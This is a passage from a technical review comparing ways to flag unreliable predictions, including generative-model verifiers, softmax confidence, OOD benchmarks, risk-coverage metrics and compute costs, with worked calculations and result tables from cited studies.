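The two factors are independent Gaussians with variance 2 and means 2 and 2 − 2μ. With the true value μ = 0, each is positive with probability 0.921, so the AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079², or 85.5%. Setting μ to −1 makes the model fit the data worse but raises the AUROC to 91.9%. As μ goes to −∞, the AUROC approaches its maximum of 92.1%, while the model's KL divergence from the truth grows without limit.

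In this example, the wrong model beats the true one only if the OOD data lie on the expected side, so the example is a weaker objection to using density than it seems. If the OOD data followed N(−2,1) instead, the model with μ near −∞ would have an AUROC of about 8%, while the true model would still have 85.5%. If OOD points were equally likely to come from either side, the odds that a point is OOD would depend only on its distance from 0, so the true density would give the best possible ranking. Density is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the anomalies, but only in coordinates where it makes sense to treat all directions alike.

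Li and colleagues found the same tension in trained models. They fitted the model behind the Mahalanobis distance, one Gaussian per class, to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, and then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. At every step, the model fit the ImageNet features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD images better. They also trained flows of different sizes on CelebA faces. The flows with the lowest likelihoods were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but beyond a certain point, detection got worse as likelihood increased.

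The last test used a Diffusion Transformer, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and scored images by its denoising loss. This score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, but failed badly on close-ups of textures. The model could often reconstruct these textures accurately from noisy versions, even though its training set contained no such images. This result extends the 2018 finding to a modern image generator.

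Li and colleagues suggest that a useful model should ignore distinctions that don't matter. Suppose a training set has equally many dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. A model that records the frequency of each breed will make every dog look 100 times as unusual as every cat. For detecting other animals, it would be better to model only "dog" and "cat". The right level of detail depends on what the user wants to detect, which can't be determined from the likelihood.

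### Including the prediction in the score

These results concern p(x), whereas the verifiers described earlier score p(x|ŷ) or p(x,ŷ). With a classifier, the prediction adds information that escapes several of the objections. By Bayes' rule, a conditional model implies a probability for the predicted label:

p(ŷ|x) = p(x|ŷ) p(ŷ) / Σₖ p(x|k) p(k)

Every term in the formula contains the likelihood of the same image, so a simple image scores higher under every label, and a change of coordinates divides every term by the same determinant. The formula also doesn't require an assumption about how errors are distributed. If the model is accurate and the image is in-distribution, the chance that the label is wrong is exactly 1 − p(ŷ|x).

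Thresholding p(x|ŷ) directly doesn't have these advantages, because the score still includes log p(x). The objections about simplicity, typicality and coordinates therefore apply in full unless the label affects the score strongly enough to outweigh them, which the penalty in Deep Verifier Networks is meant to ensure. However, p(ŷ|x) can be as high for a violin as an ordinary classifier's confidence, so a verifier that must also catch OOD inputs would need a separate measure of novelty, as in DDU.

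Regression is harder because the output is a set of continuous values. Adding the output to the score can still help a great deal. In the Navier–Stokes experiment, the joint score flagged difficult flows that had scored highly under p(x). But the output brings its own version of each problem. Simple outputs can score too high, as the empty tumour masks did, and the score also depends on the choice of coordinates. If a developer records the logarithm of a positive output instead of the output, the density is multiplied by the output's value. A prediction of 100 then gains a factor of 100 over a prediction of 1, and in a map with thousands of points these factors multiply together.

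Typicality can conflict with accuracy. In the earlier example of a humidity map with 16,384 independent Gaussian points, the average map is the forecast with the smallest expected squared error. But its log-density is 8,192 nats, or about 90 standard deviations, above that of a typical real map, so a typicality test would reject it.

To test how much this matters in practice for a classifier, researchers could take ordinary test images, compute log p(x), log p(x|ŷ) and log p(ŷ|x) from one conditional generative model, and measure how well each separates correct predictions from wrong ones. They could then repeat the comparison within groups of images that compress to about the same size. If log p(x|ŷ) does no better than log p(x), the label has too little influence on the score. If log p(x|ŷ) does much better within the groups, differences in image complexity were hiding a useful signal.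 If log p(ŷ|x) is much better than both, the verifier should compare labels for the same image instead of applying one threshold to all images.

For regression, the test should use inputs from a single region or family, unlike those in the humidity experiment. Researchers could compare how well the joint score and log p(x) detect large errors, then score the true outputs and smoothed copies of them. They should also retrain the verifier on transformed outputs, such as logarithms, while still measuring errors on the original scale. If the smoothed copies score higher than the true outputs, or the ranking of predictions changes greatly with the scale, the likelihood depends too much on smoothness or units to measure reliability.

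## Which failures should a verifier catch, and how is it scored?

Much of the disagreement between generative verifiers and in-model uncertainty is about what counts as a failure. OOD benchmarks score a detector on whether it flags inputs from another dataset, but a user wants a warning when the prediction is wrong, wherever the input came from.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, distinguish an outlier label, which depends on where the input came from, from a failure label, which depends on whether the classifier was wrong. Their example is a classifier that tells apes from bears. A photograph of a meerkat is an outlier and also a failure, because it belongs to neither class. An ape of a breed absent from the training data may still be classified correctly, in which case it is not a failure, but whether it is an outlier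 is a matter of opinion.

| Case | OOD benchmark rewards | Failure benchmark rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image, right label | Accepting | Accepting |
| Familiar image, wrong label | Accepting | Flagging |
| Known class in an unfamiliar form, right label | Depends on the benchmark | Accepting |
| Unknown class | Flagging | Flagging |

An out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark can score a perfect verifier below a detector that misses every in-distribution error, because it counts all in-distribution images as good cases. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20% of its in-distribution test images, and a perfect verifier ranks every right prediction above every wrong one. If the verifier ranks the misclassified images no differently from OOD images, its AUROC is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. A detector that perfectly separates OOD images from in-distribution ones gets 100%, even if it accepts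 every misclassified in-distribution image.

### DiffGuard with perfect labels

DiffGuard regenerates an image to fit its predicted label, and its results depend heavily on those labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the classifier with a hypothetical oracle that gives every in-distribution image its true label and every OOD image a random one. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the average AUROC rose from 90.88% to 98.43%, and FPR@95 fell from 49.08% to 7.53%. On ImageNet, AUROC rose from 71.0% to 96.6% for the version that feeds the label directly to the diffusion model.

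Part of this gap can come from the scoring. When the real classifier labels a cat as a dog, DiffGuard should find a mismatch and flag the image, but the benchmark counts this as a false alarm. The oracle removes all such cases.

A short calculation limits how large this part can be. If the classifier mislabels a share e of the in-distribution images, then

AUROC = (1 − e) · A_right + e · A_wrong

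where A_right compares only the correctly labelled in-distribution images with the OOD images, and A_wrong compares only the mislabelled ones. Correcting the labels changes A_wrong alone. With an error rate of about 5%, which is typical for CIFAR-10, it can add at most 5 points. If mislabelled images previously looked just like OOD images, A_wrong was 50%, and the correction adds about 2.4 points of the 7.55. A ResNet-50 mislabels roughly a quarter of ImageNet's validation images, so the correction could matter much more there.

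The rest of the gain must come from the random labels. A real classifier tends to give an unfamiliar image the label of the known class it most resembles. It may label a wolf as a dog, and the diffusion model then has to change the image very little. A random label such as "ship" forces an obvious change. Gao and colleagues conclude that DiffGuard can improve as classifiers become more accurate, which is plausible, but a more accurate classifier would still label the wolf as a dog. The oracle result therefore overestimates the gain from better classifiers.

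### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve measures what a user gains from a verifier. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, usually at the price of more risk, and the curve plots one against the other. The area under it, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) gives this formula for n cases:

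AURC = (1/n) Σₖ (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ r₍ᵢ₎

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the error of the prediction with the i-th highest score. For a classifier, the error is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 otherwise. For a segmentation, it can be one minus the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

For example, ranked from highest to lowest score, the ten predictions used earlier to explain AUROC were four good, one bad, two good and three bad.

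| Predictions accepted | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ones among them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 20% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 25% | 33.3% | 40% |

The average over all ten levels, the AURC, is 14.9%. A perfect ranking, with all four bad predictions at the end, would have an AURC of 11.3%. The difference of 3.7 points is the excess AURC, which is due to the ranking rather than the classifier's error rate.

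AURC penalizes confident errors heavily. If the bad prediction in fifth place moved to first, AUROC would fall from 92% to 75%, but AURC would more than double, to 35.8%. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) also reports a milder variant, AUGRC, which divides the accepted errors by all cases instead of by the accepted ones. The same move would raise AUGRC only from 12% to 16%.

Unlike AUROC, AURC also reflects the classifier's accuracy. A separate verifier doesn't change the classifier, but some competing methods, such as Monte Carlo dropout, can change its accuracy. ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict the classifier's confidence in the true class, and its inventors reported a better AUROC for errors than with dropout. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate. Counting both effects,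 dropout had the lower AURC on both datasets, so its users would have accepted fewer errors.

### How MSP performs when errors count

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several fields on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. They tested the methods on ordinary images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat softmax confidence, computed with or without dropout, across this whole range.

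The Mahalanobis distance illustrates the problem. The table gives AURC in per cent, where lower is better, for a large pre-trained network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

| Test | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of known classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |

A benchmark made only of new classes would have ranked the Mahalanobis distance first. But MSP would work better for a user whose inputs are mostly familiar, or change but still belong to the known classes.

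MSP can also look worse than it is because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax probabilities very close to 1 round to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions can't be ranked against each other. For the pre-trained network on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the predictions. With 64-bit numbers, the AUROC for detecting errors rose from 85.9% to 94.9%. A new verifier that beats MSP by a few points may therefore owe its lead to rounding in the MSP scores.

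In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) summarised the earlier studies as showing that no modern OOD detector beat MSP on failure benchmarks. They tested this on 13 networks with ImageNet-OOD, their set of 31,807 images from 637 new classes. These images come from the same larger collection as the training images, so the two sets differ mainly in content. OpenImage-O, an older test set, comes from a different source. The table gives average AUROCs in per cent. ViM combines logits with distances in feature space, and ASH-B removes weak activations before computing a score.

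| Method | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, OpenImage-O | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 90.0 | 86.9 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 89.2 | 84.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 88.3 | 81.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 65.9 |

The largest logit beats MSP at finding new classes in ImageNet-OOD but loses to it by 2.8 points at finding failures, although both tests count the new-class images as bad. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky traced the difference to the ImageNet images that the classifier mislabels. The two methods rank the new classes almost identically, but the largest logit gives the mislabelled images better scores than MSP does. This improves its result on an OOD benchmark, which counts those images as good, but a user would want them to get worse scores.

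The finding has held up only in part. Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, keeps MSP and adds a second signal. It removes the main directions of variation from an image's features and measures the remainder's distance to correctly classified training images with the same predicted label. The combined score matched or improved on MSP's excess AURC in 382 of 385 combinations of network and changed images. The gains were largest where MSP was weak. Of two networks with the same design, the one with the better MSP gained 0.08 points of AUROC and the other gained 0.42.

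In their analysis, distance to the predicted class, used alone, beat distance to the whole training set by 5.6 points. Adding MSP shrank the advantage to about 0.2 points on ordinary images, because MSP already contained most of the same information. The advantage remained useful on unusual natural photographs. A generative verifier that conditions on the label could likewise have a respectable AUROC and still add almost nothing to the classifier's own confidence score.

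### Tests that include generative models

Neither Jaeger and colleagues nor the ImageNet-OOD study tested a separate generative model, so their results don't show whether one helps. A later benchmark for medical segmentation, *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), did include a VAE. The best method measured how much the masks from an ensemble overlapped. The VAE's rank depended strongly on the dataset.

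The clearest recent comparison is *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026), which uses recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones, and separately trained a generative model on the recordings without labels. They then distorted test recordings in ways that might happen by accident, such as using the wrong sampling rate or swapping channels.

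Their best detector, SITN, uses the generative model to turn a recording into noise and checks whether the result looks like the Gaussian noise assumed in training. At the most severe change in sampling rate, its AUROC for detecting distorted recordings was 98.9%, compared with 38.3% for MSP and 14.3% for plain likelihood from the same generative model. Likelihood did poorly because the change makes a recording smoother and, as with images, simple inputs get high likelihoods.

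Bomatter and Gouk also measured how each check affected the diagnoses. The table gives the results as percentages. The mixed data contain one distorted copy of each ordinary recording.

| Check | Ordinary data: accepted | Ordinary data: accuracy | Mixed data: accepted | Mixed data: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 80.5 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| SITN | 98.5 | 80.8 | 49.5 | 80.7 |
| MSP | 88.1 | 83.8 | 89.2 | 69.3 |
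| Both | 86.9 | 84.1 | 43.7 | 84.1 |

These figures imply that SITN accepted only about 0.5% of the distorted recordings, while MSP accepted about 90%, a slightly larger share than it accepted of the ordinary ones. But on ordinary recordings, MSP raised accuracy by 3.3 points and SITN by only 0.3. The comparison isn't quite even, because MSP also rejected eight times as many ordinary recordings. Still, Bomatter and Gouk found that SITN scores did little to predict accuracy on ordinary recordings, except for the most unusual 1%.

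The result supports Li and colleagues' argument that novelty detection should not rely on classifiers for evidence. It gives less support to checking predictions with generative models, because SITN never receives the predicted label.

The experiment also shows a weakness of the failure label, which counts lucky guesses as successes. The classifier was right on about 54% of the distorted recordings, little better than guessing between two answers. A strict failure benchmark would count more than half of SITN's rejections there as false alarms, although doctors should not rely on a diagnosis that is right by luck. When a task has few possible answers, researchers should also report the classifier's accuracy on each group of inputs, so that readers can see where it is guessing.

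For verifiers that receive the prediction, the best evidence comes from the regression experiments by Raonić and colleagues, who counted large errors as failures. For classification, they only hope that the diffusion model will detect a wrong label, such as "bird" for a truck. No published test appears to compare p(x|ŷ), a regeneration check and a strong MSP baseline on the same classifier's ordinary mistakes.

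### How many warnings are right

As an earlier example showed, most flags are false alarms when bad inputs are rare, even if the verifier detects nearly all of them. Che and colleagues reported that their Deep Verifier Network flagged 98.4% of house numbers while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images. If a share π of inputs is bad, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

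π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f)

With d = 98.4% and f = 5%, this gives:

| Among 10,000 inputs | 1% bad | 10% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad inputs flagged | 98 | 984 |
| Good inputs flagged | 495 | 450 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 69% |

In the first case, detecting every bad input would leave the share at 17%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 50%.

This calculation treats every in-distribution image as good. Suppose instead that the classifier mislabels 5% of them, which is 495 of the 9,900 when 1% of inputs are foreign. The verifier also flags 495 in-distribution images, and its TNR@95 on the OOD benchmark is the same whichever 495 they are. If they are exactly the mislabelled ones, every flag is correct and only two errors are accepted. If the verifier flags in-distribution images regardless of whether they are mislabelled, only about 25 of the 495 are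 mislabelled, and about 21% of all flags are correct. The error rate among accepted predictions falls only from 6% to 5%, although the verifier has caught nearly every foreign image.

### Why easy pairs flatter a detector

Two datasets usually differ in many ways besides the objects they show. Images of house numbers are smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs and come from a different source, so a detector can separate the two without recognising any objects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that a detector's measured performance depends heavily on which OOD samples the evaluators choose.

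The ImageNet-OOD study tested this by running detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing that could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so the AUROC should be 50%. The detectors still tended to classify blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy images as familiar, but on ImageNet-OOD their AUROC stayed close to 50%.

Trained networks had a related problem. When detectors had to separate photographs of new classes from sketches of known classes, all of them had an AUROC below 50%. ViM's was 31.8%, so it usually scored the sketch as more foreign than the new object. Zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier 98% confident in the correct label, but the image's ViM score fell from higher than 99% of new-class images to higher than only 62%. A test that pairs clean photographs with a very different dataset leaves out such harmless changes, though a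 deployed system would encounter many of them.

Adding an OOD detector to MSP also helps less when the OOD images resemble the training data. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accepted a prediction only if it passed both checks, and they counted every accepted OOD image as an error. For an ImageNet classifier, adding the Mahalanobis distance to MSP lowered the average risk from 9.8% to 7.7% when the OOD images were very different from the training data. When they were similar, the risk fell only from 24.1% to 22.6%.

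Researchers have proposed several ways to make tests depend less on a convenient pair of datasets. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, used three datasets: one in-distribution, one to represent outliers during development, and another to represent them in the final test. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) generated OOD images to meet set conditions instead of taking them from another dataset, and existing detectors performed worse on them.

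### A fair comparison

A fair test would keep one trained classifier fixed throughout. The test set should include ordinary images, known classes under changed conditions, new classes that resemble the known ones, and a smaller number of inputs clearly unlike any known class. Researchers would mark each prediction right or wrong, counting any prediction on a new class as wrong, and report results for each group before combining them.

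A combined AUROC for detecting failures depends on how many of the failures are OOD images and how many are ordinary mistakes. Suppose a detector recognises every OOD image but ranks ordinary mistakes no better than chance. With 800 right predictions, 200 ordinary mistakes and 1,000 OOD images, its AUROC is 92%. With only 100 OOD images, it is 67%. The researchers should therefore state the proportions they used and show how the ranking of methods changes as OOD images become rarer.

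The selective risk used by Li, Sha and colleagues suits this test:

risk = (accepted in-distribution errors + accepted OOD inputs) / all accepted inputs

They define coverage as the share of in-distribution inputs accepted, so rejecting foreign inputs does not reduce coverage. But their main scores use the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, which a developer could not know. With thresholds chosen this way, adding a second check can never lower the score. In one experiment, they instead chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then tested them on CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. The second check raised F1, which balances errors accepted against correct predictions rejected, by 1.6 points over MSP alone. With the best thresholds for the test data, the gain would have been 4.7 points. A fair test would fix all thresholds and settings beforehand, using in-distribution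 data or outliers from a different source than those in the test.

The main comparison should be between MSP alone and MSP combined with each verifier. MSP should be computed with 64-bit numbers, and the verifiers should include an ensemble, a feature-based score such as CANARY, and generative checks with and without the predicted label. A generative check that lowers the risk only for inputs clearly unlike the training data works as a novelty detector. To show that it verifies predictions, it would also have to lower the risk on familiar images below what MSP and the feature-based score achieve together.

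Small differences in AUROC between verifiers would mean little. A classifier with a 5% error rate makes only 500 mistakes on 10,000 test images, so an AUROC of 90% for detecting them has a standard error of about one percentage point. Repeating the comparison with several classifiers would show whether the same verifier consistently scores higher.

When data come from several hospitals or regions, a verifier's score may reflect where an input came from rather than whether the prediction is good. To check for this, *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* computes the excess AURC both within each site and for all cases together. A verifier that does well only on the pooled cases has probably learned which sites are difficult, and it would be of little use to a doctor deciding which of one hospital's scans to check.

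## What separate training gains and costs

Using a generative verifier means training, storing and running a second model. The practical benefits, according to Che and colleagues, are that the classifier keeps its original accuracy and engineers can keep the verifier when they replace the classifier. A second model might also make different mistakes from the first, which would be a greater benefit, but separate training doesn't guarantee this.

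### Accuracy and access

The published gain in accuracy is small. Che and colleagues report 30 fewer errors per 10,000 images with the DVN than with ODIN or the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, and 10 fewer on CIFAR-100. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method can avoid these extra errors by taking the label from the unadjusted image. Separate training has a clearer advantage over methods that change how the predictor learns, such as DDU or Monte Carlo dropout.

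Users may still notice a difference when the labels stay the same. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images flags 500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, more than the 451 the classifier gets wrong. Someone has to review the flagged images or do without an answer.

Needing less access to the predictor may matter more than accuracy. The DVN and the joint likelihood use only the predictor's input and output, so a hospital that rents a diagnostic system could use either without seeing the system's weights, whereas the Mahalanobis distance requires internal features. The hospital would still need data to train the verifier. If the vendor doesn't share its own, the hospital can use local scans, but the score will then measure how well a case fits those scans rather than the data the predictor learned from.

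### One verifier for several predictors

In their wave experiment, Raonić and colleagues tested reuse by training one diffusion model and using it to check four predictors with different architectures: two neural operators, a U-Net and a vision transformer. For each predictor, low likelihoods went with large errors, but the likelihoods were not comparable between predictors. Engineers who replace a predictor should therefore reset the cut-off, using a few dozen of the new predictor's outputs. All four predictors had learned from the same 1,000 examples, so the test doesn't show whether a verifier still works when the new predictor has learned from different data.

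A change in the labels usually means retraining the verifier too, though a model of p(x|y) can make this easier. In a small test, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, trained a ResNet-50 on five ImageNet classes and then on five others, after which its accuracy was 82.4% on the new classes and 0% on the old ones. They also trained a separate generative model on each group of five and chose the class with the highest likelihood, which gave 82.4% on the new classes and 72.4% on the old ones. This advantage matters mainly when the old images are no longer available, since otherwise engineers can retrain the classifier on all ten classes.

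### Shared blind spots

Suppose a predictor is wrong on a share q of its inputs, and the verifier accepts a share β of those wrong predictions. Accepted errors then make up q·β of all cases, or 2% if q is 10% and β is 20%. The value of β depends on both the verifier and which errors the predictor makes.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes this dependence for language models by giving each wrong answer its own probability α of passing a check. If the predictor is right with probability p and the verifier accepts every right answer, the share of right answers among those that pass k checks is

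r_k = p / (p + (1 − p) · E[αᵏ])

Let p be 90% and the average α be 20%. If every error has a 20% chance of passing each check, one check gives r₁ = 97.8% and three checks give 99.9%. But if a fifth of the errors always pass and the rest never do, the first check still gives 97.8% and later checks add nothing. Drawing more random samples from one generative model is like the second case. The 100 codes in a DVN make the likelihood estimate more precise, but they don't help reject a wrong label to which the model assigns a high likelihood.

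Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) conclude in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* that a verifier's acceptance rate has to be measured on the errors of the model it will check. They had GPT-4o mini judge language models' solutions to school mathematics problems without access to the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The acceptance rates for the three largest models were too close to rank. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to stronger models making subtler errors.

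A stronger verifier accepted fewer wrong solutions but flagged more correct ones. On harder problems, GPT-4.1 accepted about 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions, while GPT-4o mini accepted 42%. Of every 100 solutions, GPT-4.1 flagged 46, although only 39 were wrong. It caught about 37 of those 39, so about 9 of the solutions it flagged must have been correct.

These results are only an analogy for image classifiers, but the same could easily happen with them. A better classifier makes fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining errors involve small, blurred or ambiguous objects, for which a wrong label can have a fairly high likelihood. Engineers who reuse a verifier should therefore remeasure its detection rate as well as reset its threshold.

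A shared weakness isn't always harmful. On Raonić and colleagues' rapidly oscillating curve, the diffusion model also fit poorly, which lowered the likelihood where the predictor failed and so correctly flagged the failure. A shared weakness is dangerous when both models learn the same wrong association. For example, CelebA contains few blond men, so a classifier of hair colour may learn to label men "not blond". A generative model trained on the same photographs may also assign a blond man a higher likelihood under "not blond" than under "blond", and the check would then confirm the mistake.

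### What a verifier can't know about the classifier

A verifier that receives only the image and the label cannot account for how often the classifier is right. Suppose one classifier is right 95% of the time when it answers "dog", and another is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that a certain verifier score is twice as common among right "dog" labels as among wrong ones. That score raises the odds that the label is right from 19:1 to 38:1 (97%) for the first classifier, and from 1.5:1 to 3:1 (75%) for the second. The same score should lead to different decisions, which is a reason to combine it with evidence from the classifier.

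A second classifier's prediction cannot replace that evidence. The noise-trained classifier that Gao and colleagues rejected for DiffGuard disagreed with the protected ResNet-50 on nearly 35% of ImageNet validation images. Such disagreement would make a poor warning by itself, because the ResNet-50 is wrong on roughly a quarter of the validation set and so must have been right in at least 10 of every 35 disagreements.

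Guiding DiffGuard with the protected classifier itself avoids the disagreement but makes the check less independent. The version that uses the classifier's gradients has a particular weakness. For a softmax classifier with logits f_k,

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇f_y(x) − Σₖ p(k|x) ∇f_k(x)

As p(y|x) approaches 1, the two terms cancel and the gradient shrinks towards zero. If the classifier is almost fully confident that a violin is a plane, its gradient does little to change the picture the diffusion model generates. Covering patches of the image, as DiffGuard does, may counteract this by making the classifier less confident.

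### Time and training

MSP needs no computation beyond the prediction, and an ensemble of five networks needs five runs. The computation needed for generative checks varies much more. In 2026, Javid and colleagues timed six diffusion-based detectors on an A100 graphics card, one image at a time. The last column gives each detector's average AUROC, in per cent, over the 12 dataset pairs in their main test.

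| Detector | Network runs | Seconds per image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 | 78.4 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | 89.7 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 | 78.4 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | 81.7 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 83.8 |
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 | 77.1 |

The slowest of the six detectors was also the least accurate, so more computation doesn't reliably produce a better check. The number of runs is also a poor guide to speed, because DUO's sensitivity runs are independent and can happen in parallel, while DiffPath has to finish each step before starting the next. None of the six detectors uses the predicted label.

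DiffGuard does use it, but is slow. On an older V100 card, the gradient version took about 20 seconds per image and the activation-map version about 1.9 seconds. At those speeds, one card would need about 231 days and 22 days, respectively, to check a million images.

The joint likelihood takes far less computation, at least for small wave maps. On an RTX 4090, a check took 0.21 seconds with 32 random vectors and 0.02 seconds with 2, and the AUROC was practically the same. MC-Dropout took 0.028 seconds for 32 runs, and Rate-In took 0.15 seconds. A diffusion-based check can thus be as fast as repeated runs of the predictor, but it is still much slower than a single prediction, which took about 0.001 seconds judging by the dropout times.

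Che and colleagues liken the DVN to MSP because both need a single forward pass. The encoder does need only one pass, but the decoder has to process each of the 100 codes. The computation should still be modest, since both networks have only four convolutional layers and the decoder can process the codes as a batch.

Per-image timings leave out the time spent on training. The diffusion models in Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, each took about three days to train on one A6000 card and had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50. Stopping training too early can make the score unreliable. In the wave experiment, the median log-likelihood of the training data stayed near zero for the first 150 of 500 epochs, and its link with prediction error became clear only later. DUO needs a diffusion model of the in-distribution data,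 so it avoids extra training only if one already exists. Javid and colleagues describe this requirement as a limitation where data are scarce or training is expensive.

The table compares the main options.

| Method | Access to the predictor | Extra training | If the predictor is replaced | Work per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Output probabilities | None | Reset the threshold | Almost none |
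| Mahalanobis distance | Internal features | None, but features must be fitted | Refit the features | Almost none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Control of its dropout units | Predictor must be trained with dropout | Train the new one with dropout | Several runs |
| Deep ensemble | Outputs | Several more predictors | Usually train a new ensemble | One run per network |
| DVN | Predicted label | Conditional VAE and two helper networks | Keep the verifier, retest it | 1 encoder run, 100 decoder runs |
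| Joint likelihood | Predicted output | Diffusion model of input–output pairs | Keep the verifier, reset the cut-off | 0.02 to 0.21 seconds |
| DiffGuard | Label, and gradients or activation maps | None if a suitable diffusion model exists | Keep the diffusion model, retest it | 1.9 to 20 seconds |

### Why keep the classifier?

A model that scores an image under the predicted label can also score it under every other label. Bayes' rule turns such a model into a generative classifier, which chooses

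ŷ = argmax_y [log p(x|y) + log p(y)]

If an image has a log-likelihood of −5,000 as a cat and −5,003 as a dog, and cats and dogs are equally common, the probability that it is a cat is 95%. Since the generative models can classify images this way, the discriminative network might seem unnecessary.

Li, Kumar and Pathak trained generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch and compared them on five datasets. For images, their generative classifier adds random noise to the image, has a diffusion model estimate that noise under each label, and picks the label with the smallest average error. For text, it uses a language model that starts from a label and predicts the words. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Shifted" means accuracy on data from a new source, on the group of examples where the model does worst, or both.

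| Task | Standard, ordinary data | Generative, ordinary data | Standard, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic text) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

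The generative classifier did better under every shift, though on CelebA a standard network trained with rebalanced classes came within half a point of it. Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to what each model has to learn. A standard classifier can label most waterbirds from the water behind them, and once its loss is low, training does little to teach it the shape of the bird. A generative model has to account for the whole image. In support of this, they found that the training signal from typical comments soon faded in a standard text classifier but not in the generative one.

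The advantage isn't universal. On CivilComments, the generative classifier lost almost 11 points on ordinary data. On artificial Gaussian data, a simple generative method beat logistic regression on the rarer group when the relevant feature predicted the label precisely, but did worse than logistic regression across all the data when that feature was noisy.

These results also give some evidence that two models can learn from the same labelled data and still make many different mistakes. In its worst group on Waterbirds, the standard classifier got 67.8% of images wrong, while the generative one got at most 20.6% wrong in any group. So for at least 47.2% of the images in that worst group, the generative classifier was right and the standard one was wrong. That is 70% of the standard classifier's errors there. Part of this difference may come from the pre-trained encoder that compressed the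 images. With a simpler encoder fitted to Waterbirds alone, the minimum falls from 70% to 43%. On CelebA, with the pre-trained encoder, it is 38%. The generative classifier still got up to 30.6% of the images in a CelebA group wrong.

The case for replacing the classifier is weaker on a broader task. Chen and colleagues compared models on 100 ImageNet classes. Their method, A-VARC+, uses a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which describes an image as a series of tokens from coarse to fine and multiplies their probabilities. The table gives compute in GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations per image) and accuracies in per cent.

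| Classifier | Cost | ImageNet | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 91.90 | 45.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.9 | 94.20 | 52.0 | 21.7 |
| Diffusion classifier | 415,056 | 90.30 | 53.7 | 16.2 |
| A-VARC+ | 4,649 | 89.32 | 34.0 | 10.0 |

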